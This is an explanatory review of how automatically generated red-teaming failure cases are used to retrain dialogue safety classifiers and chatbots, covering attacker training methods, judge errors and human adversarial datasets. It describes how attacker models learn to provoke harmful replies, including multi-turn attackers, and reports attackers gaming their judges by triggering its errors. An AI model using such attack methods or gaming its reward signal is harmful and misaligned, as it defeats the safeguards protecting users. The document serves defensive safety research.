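# Using automatically generated failure cases to improve dialogue safety classifiers and response generators

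## What is a failure case, and what can it be used to train?

Chatbots that run on language models sometimes write replies that insult people, encourage self-harm or help with a crime. Developers search for such replies by sending messages meant to provoke them, a practice called red teaming. They keep the conversations that went wrong and retrain the system on them. At first, people wrote most of these messages by hand, but language models now write many of them, in far larger numbers.

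A failure case is a conversation in which the system broke its rules or misjudged a message, recorded with the system's reply or verdict. An attacker, either a person or a program, writes input meant to provoke a failure, and a judge decides whether the system failed. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) allow almost anything as a judge, from a trained model that predicts whether a reply is offensive to a short program that looks for social security numbers. They also warn that a flawed judge can raise many false alarms and miss whole kinds of failure, so the quality of a collection of failure cases depends on the judge.

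An example from *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) shows why a failure case has to include the conversation as well as the reply. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless alone, but when a chatbot sends it in answer to "Should I hurt myself?", it urges the user to injure themselves.

### The generator and the safety classifier

Either the generator or the safety classifier could have prevented the failure. The generator writes the chatbot's replies. The safety classifier reads a message or a reply, usually with the conversation so far, and labels it safe or unsafe. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-stage system that combines them. The classifier checks both the user's message and the generator's reply, and if it flags either one, the system sends a fixed line such as "I'm sorry,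 I'm not sure what to say" or changes the subject.

In a two-stage system, the harmful reply reaches the user only if the generator writes it and the classifier lets it through, so the conversation contains an error by each model. If the classifier had caught the reply, the user would have seen the fixed line, but the generator would still have made its error, and a developer who looked only at what users saw would miss it. Some evaluations therefore record the two models' results separately. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a small test of a classifier wrapped around a small generator, sorts its 970 prompts by four outcomes: an answer, a refusal by the generator, a block on the incoming message, or a block on the outgoing reply.

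How much of the conversation the classifier reads also matters, as does whether it is labelling a user message or a reply. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained one classifier to do both as separate tasks, on the grounds that users mostly ask for things and chatbots mostly provide them. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced two classifiers, one for the user's message and one that saw only the reply, with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the message before it. Human attackers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries against the new classifier, about half the rate for the old pair (13 in 695,000). But two is a very small count, and the new classifier was also a larger model than the reply-only one, so the extra context may explain only part of the gain.

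### Four training items from one conversation

The failed exchange can enter training in several forms:

| Training item | What it contains in the example | Model it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled example | The question and the reply, with the label "unsafe" | Safety classifier |
| Reply to suppress | The question and the reply, as an output to make less probable | Generator |
| Better reply | The question, with an answer to imitate | Generator |
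| Preference pair | The question, with the better answer marked "chosen" and the original marked "rejected" | Generator |

Training the classifier requires only a label for each message, so nobody has to work out what the chatbot should have answered. The classifier outputs the probability that a message is unsafe, and each training step moves that probability towards the correct label. The training set also needs harmless messages, or the classifier could learn to flag every enthusiastic agreement. Dinan and colleagues mixed nine safe messages with each offensive one. Inan and colleagues built the data for Llama Guard by taking opening messages from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness and generating new replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Their in-house experts then labelled both the message and the reply in 13,997 pairs.

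The bluntest way to correct the generator is to make the bad reply less probable. Ordinary training adjusts the generator's parameters, θ, so that the log-probability of a reference reply goes up. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, reverse the sign for a bad reply y to an input x:

θ ← θ − α ∇ log P(y | x)

Here α is the size of the step. They repeat the step until the generator no longer gives y enough probability to count as a failure. After each step they also take an ordinary training step on normal conversation, which they found necessary to preserve the generator's original performance. The penalty still sometimes made common words from the bad replies improbable in ordinary text, so He and Glass had to exempt a short list of them, including "you", "me" and "do". In "Yes, you should definitely do it!", the penalty would still apply to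 "yes", "should", "definitely" and "it", none of which is harmful.

Suppressing a bad reply doesn't teach the generator which reply to give instead. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so whatever probability the bad reply loses goes to other replies, and the training item doesn't determine which. Another bad reply, such as "Sure, go ahead", could gain as much as a good answer does. So the generator, unlike the classifier, also needs an acceptable answer to learn from.

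Xu and colleagues faced a version of this problem when cleaning training data. The simplest method is to delete every example that a safety classifier flags. They point out that a generator trained on the remaining data would have no examples of hostile language to learn from and, since their models often copied the input, might respond to abuse by repeating it. Their alternative is to keep the flagged examples but replace the target reply with a change of subject, beginning "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" Training the generator to imitate these replies is called supervised fine-tuning.

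Changing the subject is a bad answer to the self-harm question, though. When a person expresses or implies an intent to harm themselves, Llama Guard's guidelines require the reply to link to appropriate health resources, so even a warm, supportive reply without the links breaks the rule. Xu and colleagues left replies to self-harm outside the scope of their work. The fixed line in a two-stage system is also a bad answer, because the classifier can correctly flag the generator's reply and the user still gets "I'm not sure what to say". Someone has to decide what a good answer is, based on the developer's rules as well as the failure.

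A preference pair uses the bad reply and the better one together. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for safety training, in which the rejected reply contains harmful content and the chosen reply refuses to produce it. The common method for learning from such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues. For a conversation x, a chosen reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, it minimizes

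−log σ( β [ log( P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

P is the generator in training, P₀ is a fixed reference model (typically the generator before this training), σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the chosen reply gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those P₀ assigns.

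Developers can produce pairs of preferred and rejected replies without writing either reply themselves. *QA-LIGN* (2025) sends the same attack prompts to a safety-tuned model and an uncensored variant of it, and always labels the safety-tuned model's reply as preferred. This takes little effort, but when the safety-tuned model replies badly, its reply is still labelled as preferred.

A generator can also learn to rank the replies in its training pairs without changing what it writes. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes three attempts at DPO, none of which stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model almost always ranked the chosen reply above the rejected one during training, yet its own replies did not change. According to the report, the training score compares two given texts, while the model's behaviour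 depends on the first word it generates when writing freely. The dataset was small and the model had a strong tendency to comply, so the learned preference did not change that first word. This is one small model, but the same thing can happen in any model, because the DPO formula rewards a difference between two replies and the generator may write a third.

Imitation was still the most common choice in one large sample. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) classifies 1,601 safety repairs, of which 56% used supervised fine-tuning and 28% used preference optimization. Each repair was limited to one GPU and about 30 minutes, which discouraged reinforcement learning, so the shares may differ at a large laboratory. To keep the generator close to the original model, 63% of the repairs also penalized drift or included some ordinary instruction data. He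 and Glass's ordinary steps served the same purpose.

### Precision, recall, F1 and attack success rate

Suppose an attacker sends 100 inputs to a generator and the judge labels 20 of the replies harmful. The attack success rate, the share of attack inputs that produce a failure according to the judge, is 20%. A safety classifier then screens the 100 replies and flags 25, of which 15 are harmful and 10 are harmless.

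- Precision is the share of flagged replies that really are harmful: 15 out of 25, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of harmful replies that the classifier flags: 15 out of 20, or 75%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to about 67%.

Five harmful replies get past the classifier, so the attack success rate against the two-stage system is 5%. The classifier also blocks 10 of the 80 harmless replies, which is a form of over-refusal (refusing, deflecting or blocking a harmless message).

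Plain accuracy would hide most of this. The classifier above classifies 85 of 100 replies correctly, but one that never flags anything would classify 80 correctly, with a recall of zero. *CHILLGuard* (2026) prefers F1 because safety datasets often contain far more examples of one class than the other. As a real example, the first classifier that Dinan and colleagues trained reached a precision of 85.3%, a recall of 81.5% and an F1 of 83.4% on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, about nine in ten of which were safe.

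Dinan and colleagues used the same measure to test whether context helps. On offensive replies that people had written to fit into a conversation, their best classifier scored an F1 of 59.0 when given only the reply and 66.4 when also given the preceding conversation. A simpler classifier, which averages word vectors and so discards information about who said what, fell from 37.1 to 23.6 with the extra text. A failure such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is therefore useful for training a classifier only if the classifier's design lets it connect the reply to the question.

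F1 scores from different test sets are not comparable. *SentGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 88.3 for the open classifier WildGuard-7B on full replies across five benchmarks, but this does not show five points of progress over the 2019 score of 83.4. A classifier with a high F1 can also refuse too much ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that the previous version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of ordinary production traffic and that this limited its use; the new system flagged 0.05%.

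Attack success rate depends on the judge. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares two judge models from different families and finds that they largely agree on over-refusal but differ substantially on whether a reply complied with a harmful request. A low rate may also mean only that the generator refuses often. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) also reports a refusal rate to separate refusals from harmless answers.

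### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means repeatedly attacking a model to find inputs it gets wrong, then retraining it on those inputs. Each cycle is called a round. A retrained model no longer fails on the old inputs, so a new attack is needed to find where it fails now. Much of the early work was on images, where an algorithm can find inputs that break the model. Text is harder, as Dinan and colleagues explain, because a small edit can change what a sentence means, and a person will notice this where a weaker model may not. For example, if "hurt" is changed to "help" in "Should I hurt myself?", a harmful reply can become harmless, so a program that made this edit and kept the old label would teach the classifier a mistake. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early safety work added failure cases to the fine-tuning data, later work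 used them in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and more recent methods train an attacker and a generator in alternation.

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and soon took it offline. The company's explanation, in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), was that a coordinated group of users had exploited a weakness its stress tests missed. Xu and colleagues use the episode to argue that developers must expect attacks, and Perez and colleagues use it to argue for finding and fixing failures before release.

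Judging whether retraining on failure cases works involves three questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether the safety classifier gets better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones. The second is whether the generator itself writes fewer harmful replies, without a classifier to catch them. The third is whether the failures have gone away or have moved to conversations that no attacker has tried yet. For example, a chatbot that has stopped encouraging the person who asks "Should I hurt myself?" may still encourage someone who words the question differently.

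## How are failure cases generated automatically?

Most later work on machine-written attacks builds on an experiment that Perez and colleagues ran at DeepMind. They attacked Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a chatbot made from a 280-billion-parameter language model and a hand-written prompt that cast it as a polite assistant. The attacker was the same language model with a different prompt. For the judge, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter version of the model to recognise offensive messages.

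Each failure case came out of the same three steps:

1. The attacker writes a question that could open a conversation.
2. The chatbot replies.
3. The judge reads the question and the reply and outputs r, the probability that the reply is offensive. A reply with an r of 0.5 or more counts as a failure.

Nobody has to write the questions or read the replies, so a developer with enough computing power can run the loop hundreds of thousands of times. People still influenced the results, because the classifier that judged the replies was trained to identify offensive language using Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset of labelled conversations in which Xu and colleagues paid people to provoke chatbots.

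### Four ways to write the questions

Perez and colleagues tried four kinds of attacker, each building on the results of an earlier one.

In zero-shot generation, the attacker model gets an instruction and no examples. "Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" had the attacker continue a numbered list titled "List of questions to ask someone". Each next word was picked at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigned, so repeated runs produced different questions. This yielded 500,000 distinct questions. The instruction didn't ask for provocative questions, and most were ordinary small talk about jobs, family and hobbies.

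Few-shot generation adds examples to the instruction. Before each new question, the program put five of the zero-shot questions into the list, choosing each with a probability proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the judge's score for the reply to that question. The temperature T controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. Perez and colleagues set it to 0.1, which makes a question with a score of 0.9 about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the ratio would be only about two. The attacker's parameters don't change, and it continues a list that now contains questions that have worked before.

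Supervised fine-tuning changes the attacker's parameters by training it to imitate the zero-shot questions that drew offensive replies. Of these questions, 90% were used for training, with the rest held out to check progress. Training made only one pass through the data because longer training would have made the attacker's questions less varied.

In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes a question, receives a reward that depends on the reply, and becomes more likely to write questions that earn high rewards. The reward was −log(1 − r), which is about 0.7 when r is 0.5 and about 4.6 when r is 0.99. Output without a question mark received a reward of −3. Training began from the fine-tuned attacker.

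An attacker that pursues only this reward can end up writing one successful question over and over. To prevent this, Perez and colleagues added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(w) log( p(w) / p₀(w) )

Here w runs over the possible next words (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words), p is the current attacker's distribution and p₀ is its distribution before reinforcement learning. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as training moves p away from p₀. Training minimized α times this penalty plus (1 − α) times the usual reinforcement-learning loss, so a smaller α lets the attacker move further from ordinary questions. They tried α = 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3.

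### Difficulty and diversity

The zero-shot questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, which gave 18,444 failures. The other attackers had higher success rates, but their questions resembled one another more:

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
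| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| People | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

BLEU counts the short word sequences that two texts share. Self-BLEU applies it between each question and others from the same source, so a high value means the questions are alike.

With α at 0.3, the attacker succeeded more than eleven times as often as the zero-shot one, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It had learned to ask what someone would do if they were invisible because this often drew an offensive reply, and nothing in the reward encouraged other questions. This trade-off between difficulty (how often a question causes a failure) and diversity matters for repair because the failures are meant to become training data. Thousands of variations on the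 invisibility question could teach a model to handle that question and little else, whereas the zero-shot failures are more varied but took 500,000 attempts to collect.

Smaller models show the same pattern. In *No Offense Taken*, Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) repeated the experiment using GPT-2 Large (about 770 million parameters) to attack BlenderBot, a public chatbot. Their zero-shot questions drew offensive replies 1.67% of the time, with a self-BLEU of 37. When they fine-tuned the attacker on few-shot questions and then applied reinforcement learning, the rate rose to 68.91% and self-BLEU to 59. One sexual word appeared in 83% of that attacker's lines. When reinforcement learning started from the zero-shot failures instead, the rate reached only 4.15% and self-BLEU stayed near 39. The few-shot questions already overused such words, so the training seems to have amplified that bias.

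The trade-off is steep for reinforcement learning but not for every method. Perez and colleagues also tried an attacker with 7 billion parameters. Lowering the few-shot temperature to 0.001 raised its success rate from 4.3% to 13.4%, while self-BLEU rose only from 32.5 to 33.7. This attacker did better on both measures than the people in the table. However, 36% of its questions were themselves offensive, compared with about 5% of its zero-shot questions. Failures that begin with an abusive user are less useful for finding out how a chatbot treats polite users.

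### How the questions compare with human ones

For the bottom row of the table, Perez and colleagues gave the same chatbot the 2,598 questions that open conversations in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. The reinforcement-learning attacker with α at 0.4 roughly matched these human-written questions in success rate and variety. The human questions were much more often offensive themselves, so people and machines seem to have found somewhat different failures.

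Perez and colleagues looked for such differences by picking out the 100 noun phrases in the chatbot's replies that were most strongly linked to an offensive verdict, such as "an idiot" and "this joke". Of these, 37 did not occur in the human dataset. They did the same for the attacker's questions, where 35 of the top 100 phrases did not occur in what the human attackers had written.

These counts only weakly support the claim that automated testing finds failures people miss. The replies in the human dataset came from other chatbots, so a phrase may be missing because those chatbots never used it, whatever people asked. There were also far more machine-generated questions, and a larger sample will contain more phrases. A fairer test would give people the same chatbot and a comparable budget. Perez and colleagues present their method as a complement to human testing.

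An automated attacker is easier to redirect to a new kind of failure than a group of human attackers. In one experiment, changing the instruction to ask for questions about phone numbers produced 100,000 questions, and a short text-matching rule found phone numbers in 3,206 of the chatbot's replies. Of the 2,790 different numbers in those replies, 479 appeared in the chatbot's training data. About 200 of these were helpline numbers, which the chatbot sometimes gave out in the wrong context.

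### Repairs that Perez and colleagues proposed

Perez and colleagues suggested many ways to use these failures but tested none of them. They found that one of the chatbot's offensive jokes occurred 546 times in the training data, and suggested deleting such passages before training the next version. They also suggested blocking certain phrases, adding examples to the chatbot's introduction in which it rejects a bad premise, and making the bad replies less likely through negative training like He and Glass's. Their most ambitious idea was to train the attacker and the chatbot together. Because they did not retrain the chatbot on the 18,444 failures, their results show that a language model can find failures in bulk, but not whether those failures are useful training data.

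### Searching for different kinds of attack

Later researchers mostly tried to get variety without making attacks less successful. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) attributes the collapse in variety to the training objective, which rewards an attacker as much for repeating questions that work as for finding new ones. A stronger KL penalty preserves variety only by keeping the attacker similar to a model that was never good at attacking, and no setting of the penalty gave both variety and success in the paper's tests.

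Their solution was to pay the attacker for novelty. The program keeps every question the attacker has written so far, and the reward for a new question x that draws the reply y becomes

R(y) − β D − λ log π(x) + λ₁ B₁(x) + λ₂ B₂(x)

R(y) is the judge's score, and D is the KL penalty, with weight β. The term −λ log π(x) is an entropy bonus that encourages randomness because it is larger for questions to which the attacker assigns low probability. B₁ and B₂ reduce a question's reward each time the attacker repeats it. B₁ falls when x shares word sequences with earlier questions, and B₂ falls when x is close to them in meaning, as measured by a model that turns sentences into vectors.

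Most of the improvement came from the novelty terms. The entropy bonus alone left the overlap in wording unchanged, and sampling at a higher temperature fell well short of the full method. A random attacker can keep rewording what it has already tried because it has no record of its earlier attempts. The curiosity-driven attacker also drew more toxic replies than the standard methods from two chatbots trained to follow instructions, perhaps because its exploration found weaknesses that the others missed.

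*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) reports that attackers trained with novelty rewards still collapse, or stay varied but fail to find attacks that work. The paper instead uses a training method called a GFlowNet. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, which an attacker can achieve by always writing the single best question. A GFlowNet trains the attacker to produce each question with a probability proportional to its reward, so it should write two very different questions equally often if they work equally well.

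Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, took a different route and made variety part of the bookkeeping. They lay out a grid, called an archive, with ten categories of harm along one side and ten styles of attack (such as role play) along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the best attack found so far for that combination. The search then repeats these steps:

1. The program picks an attack from the archive at random and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current attack is weak.
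2. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the new cell, first changing the harm and then the style.
3. If the result is too similar to the original, the program discards it.
4. The target model replies to the new attack, and a judge compares this reply with the one that the cell's current attack drew. The attack with the more harmful reply keeps the cell.

The rewriting lets the search reuse a technique that works for one type of harm on others, and versions of the search without this reuse did worse. The judge compares two replies rather than giving each a numerical score, because once attacks reach the maximum score, the scores can't be used to rank them.

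After 2,000 repetitions, about 92% of the attacks in the archive worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, two safety-trained Meta models. This rate isn't comparable to the 3.7% for zero-shot questions, because Perez and colleagues counted every question their attacker wrote, while the 92% covers only the 100 attacks that remained after selection.

There was also a trade-off between difficulty and diversity here, though a milder one. Without the similarity check, 99% of the attacks in the archive worked, but self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 (on a scale from 0 to 1) because the search had copied the same successful attacks into many cells. So filling every cell doesn't guarantee 100 different attacks. The grid also limits what the search can find, because it has no cell for a kind of harm that nobody listed. Even so, Samvelyan (2024) reports in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*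 that the method helped Meta evaluate and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models.

Keeping only one attack per cell yields little training data, at most 100 attacks from a full run. *RainbowPlus* (2025) removes this limit by letting each cell hold many attacks. At each step, it generates 20 rewrites and keeps every one that scores above a threshold and differs enough in wording. The harm categories and attack styles still come from a fixed list.

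### Attackers that hold a conversation

Some failures take more than one message to provoke. Perez and colleagues had their attacker and chatbot take turns for up to 16 messages, and instructed the attacker to provoke the chatbot subtly. The share of offensive replies tended to rise as conversations went on, and a chatbot that had already given several offensive replies was more likely to give another. The attacker received the chatbot's replies as input but had not been trained to use them.

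*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system whose attacker reads each reply before writing its next message, for up to five turns. The attacker is trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which it makes several attempts at the same goal. Attempts that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it less likely. The system scores each turn separately, so the attacker can learn which message made an attempt succeed or fail. The paper contrasts this attacker with the one in SEMA, another 2026 method, which writes all its messages before seeing any replies.

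An attacker with 14 billion parameters, trained against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, succeeded on 79.5% of HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, in a single message and on 91% over several turns. SEMA reached 84.5%. On the held-out part of AdvBench, the list from which both methods drew their training goals, SEMA scored 92.5% and the other attacker 90%. Seeing the replies may therefore help most with unfamiliar goals, although two lists are weak evidence for that.

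Much of the success came from the set-up, since the same model without attack training already reached about 60% on HarmBench with the same instructions and number of turns. However, removing a model's refusals isn't enough to make it a strong attacker. Models whose developers had done only this mostly did far worse, scoring between 11.5% and 55% on the same benchmark.

These attackers start from a list of goals, whereas the one that Perez and colleagues built had to discover what the chatbot did badly. The list guarantees some variety in the harms but not in the methods of persuasion. During training, the Microsoft attacker settled on a narrow set of ways to frame its requests, as earlier attackers had. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two recent remedies that keep the choice of words more random. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other kept the wording random but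 didn't change the dominant strategy. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding with the entropy bonus that random wording doesn't produce new ideas. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding strategies that differ from earlier ones, but they have not yet tried this. They also suspect that the narrow attacks limited the defending model they trained alongside the attacker.

### How judge errors get into the data

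Every number so far depends on a judge, which can flag an acceptable reply (a false failure) or miss a harmful one (a missed failure). In training data, these errors become wrong labels, known as label noise. A false failure can teach a safety classifier to block harmless messages, or a generator to avoid a good answer. If the developer also uses unflagged replies as safe examples, each missed failure becomes a harmful reply labeled "safe".

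False failures are a particular problem when real ones are rare. If a judge wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless replies, it would produce nearly 10,000 false failures over 500,000 questions, more than half as many as the 18,444 failures that Perez and colleagues counted. The 2% is hypothetical, but their judge was 84.5% accurate on the human dataset, so its rate could be that high. One of the replies it scored as most likely to be offensive was "You should never listen to other people. They are all idiots." The attacker had asked for the worst advice the chatbot had ever received, so the reply is arguably a good answer.

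Judges can also make systematic errors, which are worse than random ones because a model trained on the labels can learn the pattern. Perez and colleagues found that their judge flagged the attacker's questions 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. In the judge's training data, a person always spoke first and was usually the ruder party, so the judge had learned to flag the first speaker more often. When they put "Hello" before each question, which made the question the second turn, the share of flagged questions fell by a factor of 3.5.

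An attacker trained on a judge's scores will also learn from the judge's mistakes. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model with extensive safety training. They print four examples, with toxicity scores between 51% and 94%. In the highest-scoring one, a user wonders about being a doctor, and the chatbot politely replies that this isn't feasible because the user is a language model. The other three replies are also courteous, confused and hardly toxic. All four look more like errors by the judge that the attacker had learned to trigger than like successful attacks, which is how Hong and colleagues present them. If the other 192 are similar, retraining on them would mostly teach the chatbot not to be confused.

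Missed failures are harder to notice, since nobody looks at conversations that the judge passed. Perez and colleagues also used the judge's score to choose the few-shot examples, select the fine-tuning data and set the reward. The attacker therefore gets no reward for kinds of offence that the judge can't detect, and training steers it towards kinds that the judge can detect. Generating more questions with the same judge won't correct this. Lowering the score at which a reply counts as a failure will catch some of the missed cases, but it will also flag more inoffensive replies.

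People disagree about these verdicts too, which limits how accurate any judge can be. When Samvelyan and colleagues compared verdicts on 100 attacks and replies, two people agreed on 83% of them, while GPT-4 agreed with people on 81% and Llama Guard on 78%. For general safety, then, an automatic judge agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with each other. In cybersecurity the gap was wider. The automatic judge counted every attack in the archive as a success against all four target models, but human experts confirmed 94% and 92% of these successes for the two smaller models and 80% for the two larger ones.

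Developers can partly compensate for a judge's errors in several ways. Perez and colleagues recommend having people or other classifiers check what a judge flags when it raises many false alarms. Samvelyan and colleagues used one model to decide which attack to keep in each cell and two others to measure the results, so an attack that only exploited the first judge's weaknesses would be less likely to count as a success. The separation was incomplete because one of those two, Llama Guard, also supplied the scores used to identify weak cells during the search. Bullwinkel and colleagues added fixed rules to their judge after finding that the attacker often answered the harmful request itself instead of getting the target to answer it. Under these rules, the attacker's message scores zero if it contains the numbered lists, headings or blocks of code typical of such an answer.

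## What did earlier work with human attackers report?

Before anyone used language models to write attacks in bulk, researchers at Facebook (later Meta) had people provoke failures in safety classifiers and chatbots. They then retrained the models on those failures, a step that Perez and colleagues left out, and measured the result. Their studies from 2019 to 2023 are the precedent for using machine-generated failures as training data.

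### Three rounds of attacks on a classifier

Dinan and colleagues started with their Wikipedia-trained classifier and asked crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) to write offensive messages that it would label safe. Workers judged a message offensive if they thought it would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with someone they had just met online. They could earn five points, with two attempts at each, and saw the classifier's label after every attempt so they could learn from failed ones. The points had no cash value.

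Each round produced 1,000 messages that fooled the classifier. Dinan and colleagues then retrained it on these messages, those from any earlier rounds, and the Wikipedia comments. The workers attacked the retrained version in the next round. From the second round on, a message counted only if it fooled both the original classifier and the latest one.

The workers found each new version of the classifier harder to beat. Their average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The tally of all their attempts, successful or not, is more informative. In the second round, the retrained classifier caught 59% of the messages that got past the original one, and in the third it caught 78%. The workers wrote these messages after the retraining, so the classifier could not have caught them by memorizing old attacks.

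### Failure cases compared with ordinary examples

Retraining on 3,000 new offensive messages might help a classifier even if none of the messages had fooled it. To test this, Dinan and colleagues collected a control set of the same size, giving workers the same definition of "offensive" but no classifier to fool.

About 18% of the control messages contained an obscenity, compared with 2.6% of the first-round attacks and 1.2% of the third-round attacks. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the control messages and 9.8% of the third-round attacks. Some attackers used figures of speech, such as "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive.

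Dinan and colleagues split each set in the same way, with 2,400 offensive messages for training, 300 for tuning and 300 for testing. These are the F1 scores on the attack messages they had set aside for testing:

| Classifier | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on Wikipedia comments | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained on the control messages | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 | 41.8 |
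| Retrained on the attacks | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 | 67.6 |

The original classifier's recall and F1 are zero in the first row because the attack set included only messages it had labelled safe. It was still useful, scoring 68.1 on the control messages. But any retrained version that caught even one attack would have beaten it on the attack set, so the rise from 0 to 67.6 is very weak evidence for the value of failure cases.

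The comparison with the control is much better evidence. The control classifier had learned from just as many new examples, and nobody had selected the test messages to fool it, but it still scored 26 points lower.

The gap between the two classifiers also grew each round. In the first round it was only about 10 points, so training on ordinary offensive messages fixed most of the failures the first attackers had found. Of the 100 offensive messages in the third-round test, the control classifier caught 8 and the classifier retrained on attacks caught 50. By then, the workers were attacking a classifier that had learned from two rounds of failures, so they had to find less obvious messages. More ordinary data was unlikely to cover these, and the control classifier's score on the attacks barely changed after it trained on a third thousand examples.

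There are reasons to read the 67.6 cautiously. The final classifier still missed half of the third-round attacks, even though workers had written them to fool its predecessor. When workers attacked the final classifier directly and could write their messages as replies in a conversation, their average score rose back to 2.89. Retraining also lowered the classifier's precision on Wikipedia comments. On the control messages, it scored 83.7, compared with 88.0 for the classifier trained on messages of that kind.

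### Attacking the chatbot instead of the classifier

Xu and colleagues argued that a developer who wants a safe chatbot should collect attacks on the chatbot itself, so they built the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. Workers held 14-message conversations with a chatbot, tried to goad it into an unsafe reply, and marked each of its replies as safe or unsafe. Three other people then checked the labels.

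The dataset contains 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and the chatbots wrote a third of those. People wrote the rest while trying to provoke a failure, so a classifier trained on the dataset learns to recognise the provocations as well as the chatbots' offensive replies.

Many workers began by swearing at the chatbot. Chatbots answered about a third of offensive messages with something offensive, compared with 12.9% of inoffensive ones, but these conversations added little because existing classifiers could already detect profanity. When Xu and colleagues changed the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics, workers got more unsafe replies while writing fewer unsafe messages themselves. Workers also became more successful with practice and towards the end of each conversation, perhaps because they had learned that chatbot's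 weaknesses.

Several of the chatbots the workers attacked already had safety measures. A 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot gave offensive replies 29% of the time without a safety classifier and about 10% of the time with one. Xu and colleagues warn against ranking the systems by these rates because the workers' skill varied over the months of collection. But the conversations include failures that an earlier safety classifier had missed.

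### What the new conversations did for the classifier

Xu and colleagues' earlier classifiers were trained on the Wikipedia comments and all the messages that Dinan and colleagues collected. These classifiers scored an F1 of about 61 on the new dataset's test set. Adding the new conversations to the training data raised the F1 to 80.8, while scores on the older test sets stayed about the same or dropped by a point or two.

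Unlike the old data, the new data came from adversarial conversations with chatbots and gave the classifier several messages of context. To separate these effects, Xu and colleagues trained another version of the classifier on one message at a time. It scored 78.3, so context accounts for 2.5 of the roughly 20 points gained. They conclude that the adversarial element mattered most.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the experiment, which had no equivalent of the 2019 control set. The new training data also contained tens of thousands of additional labelled messages, including replies written by the same chatbots that appear in the test. A fair control would have been the same number of labelled messages from friendly conversations with those chatbots. In the peer-reviewed version of the work, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) attribute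 the classifier's advantage to its being the only one trained on data closely resembling the test. Part of the 17-point gain that remains without context could therefore come from training on chatbot conversations, adversarial or not.

The choice of starting model can matter nearly as much as the failure data. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier of similar size on the same data as the final 2019 classifier, but with better initial training on Reddit conversations. It scored 80.4 on the 2019 attacks, compared with 67.6 for the 2019 classifier. Some of this difference may arise because workers chose those attacks to fool the older family of classifiers, and a model with different initial training doesn't make all the same mistakes.

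### Screening replies and retraining the generator

A higher F1 is useful only if users see fewer harmful replies. Xu and colleagues measured this using 180 conversations in which workers had attacked a chatbot. Each system wrote the next reply, and people rated it. According to the project's website, they rated no other replies in the conversation.

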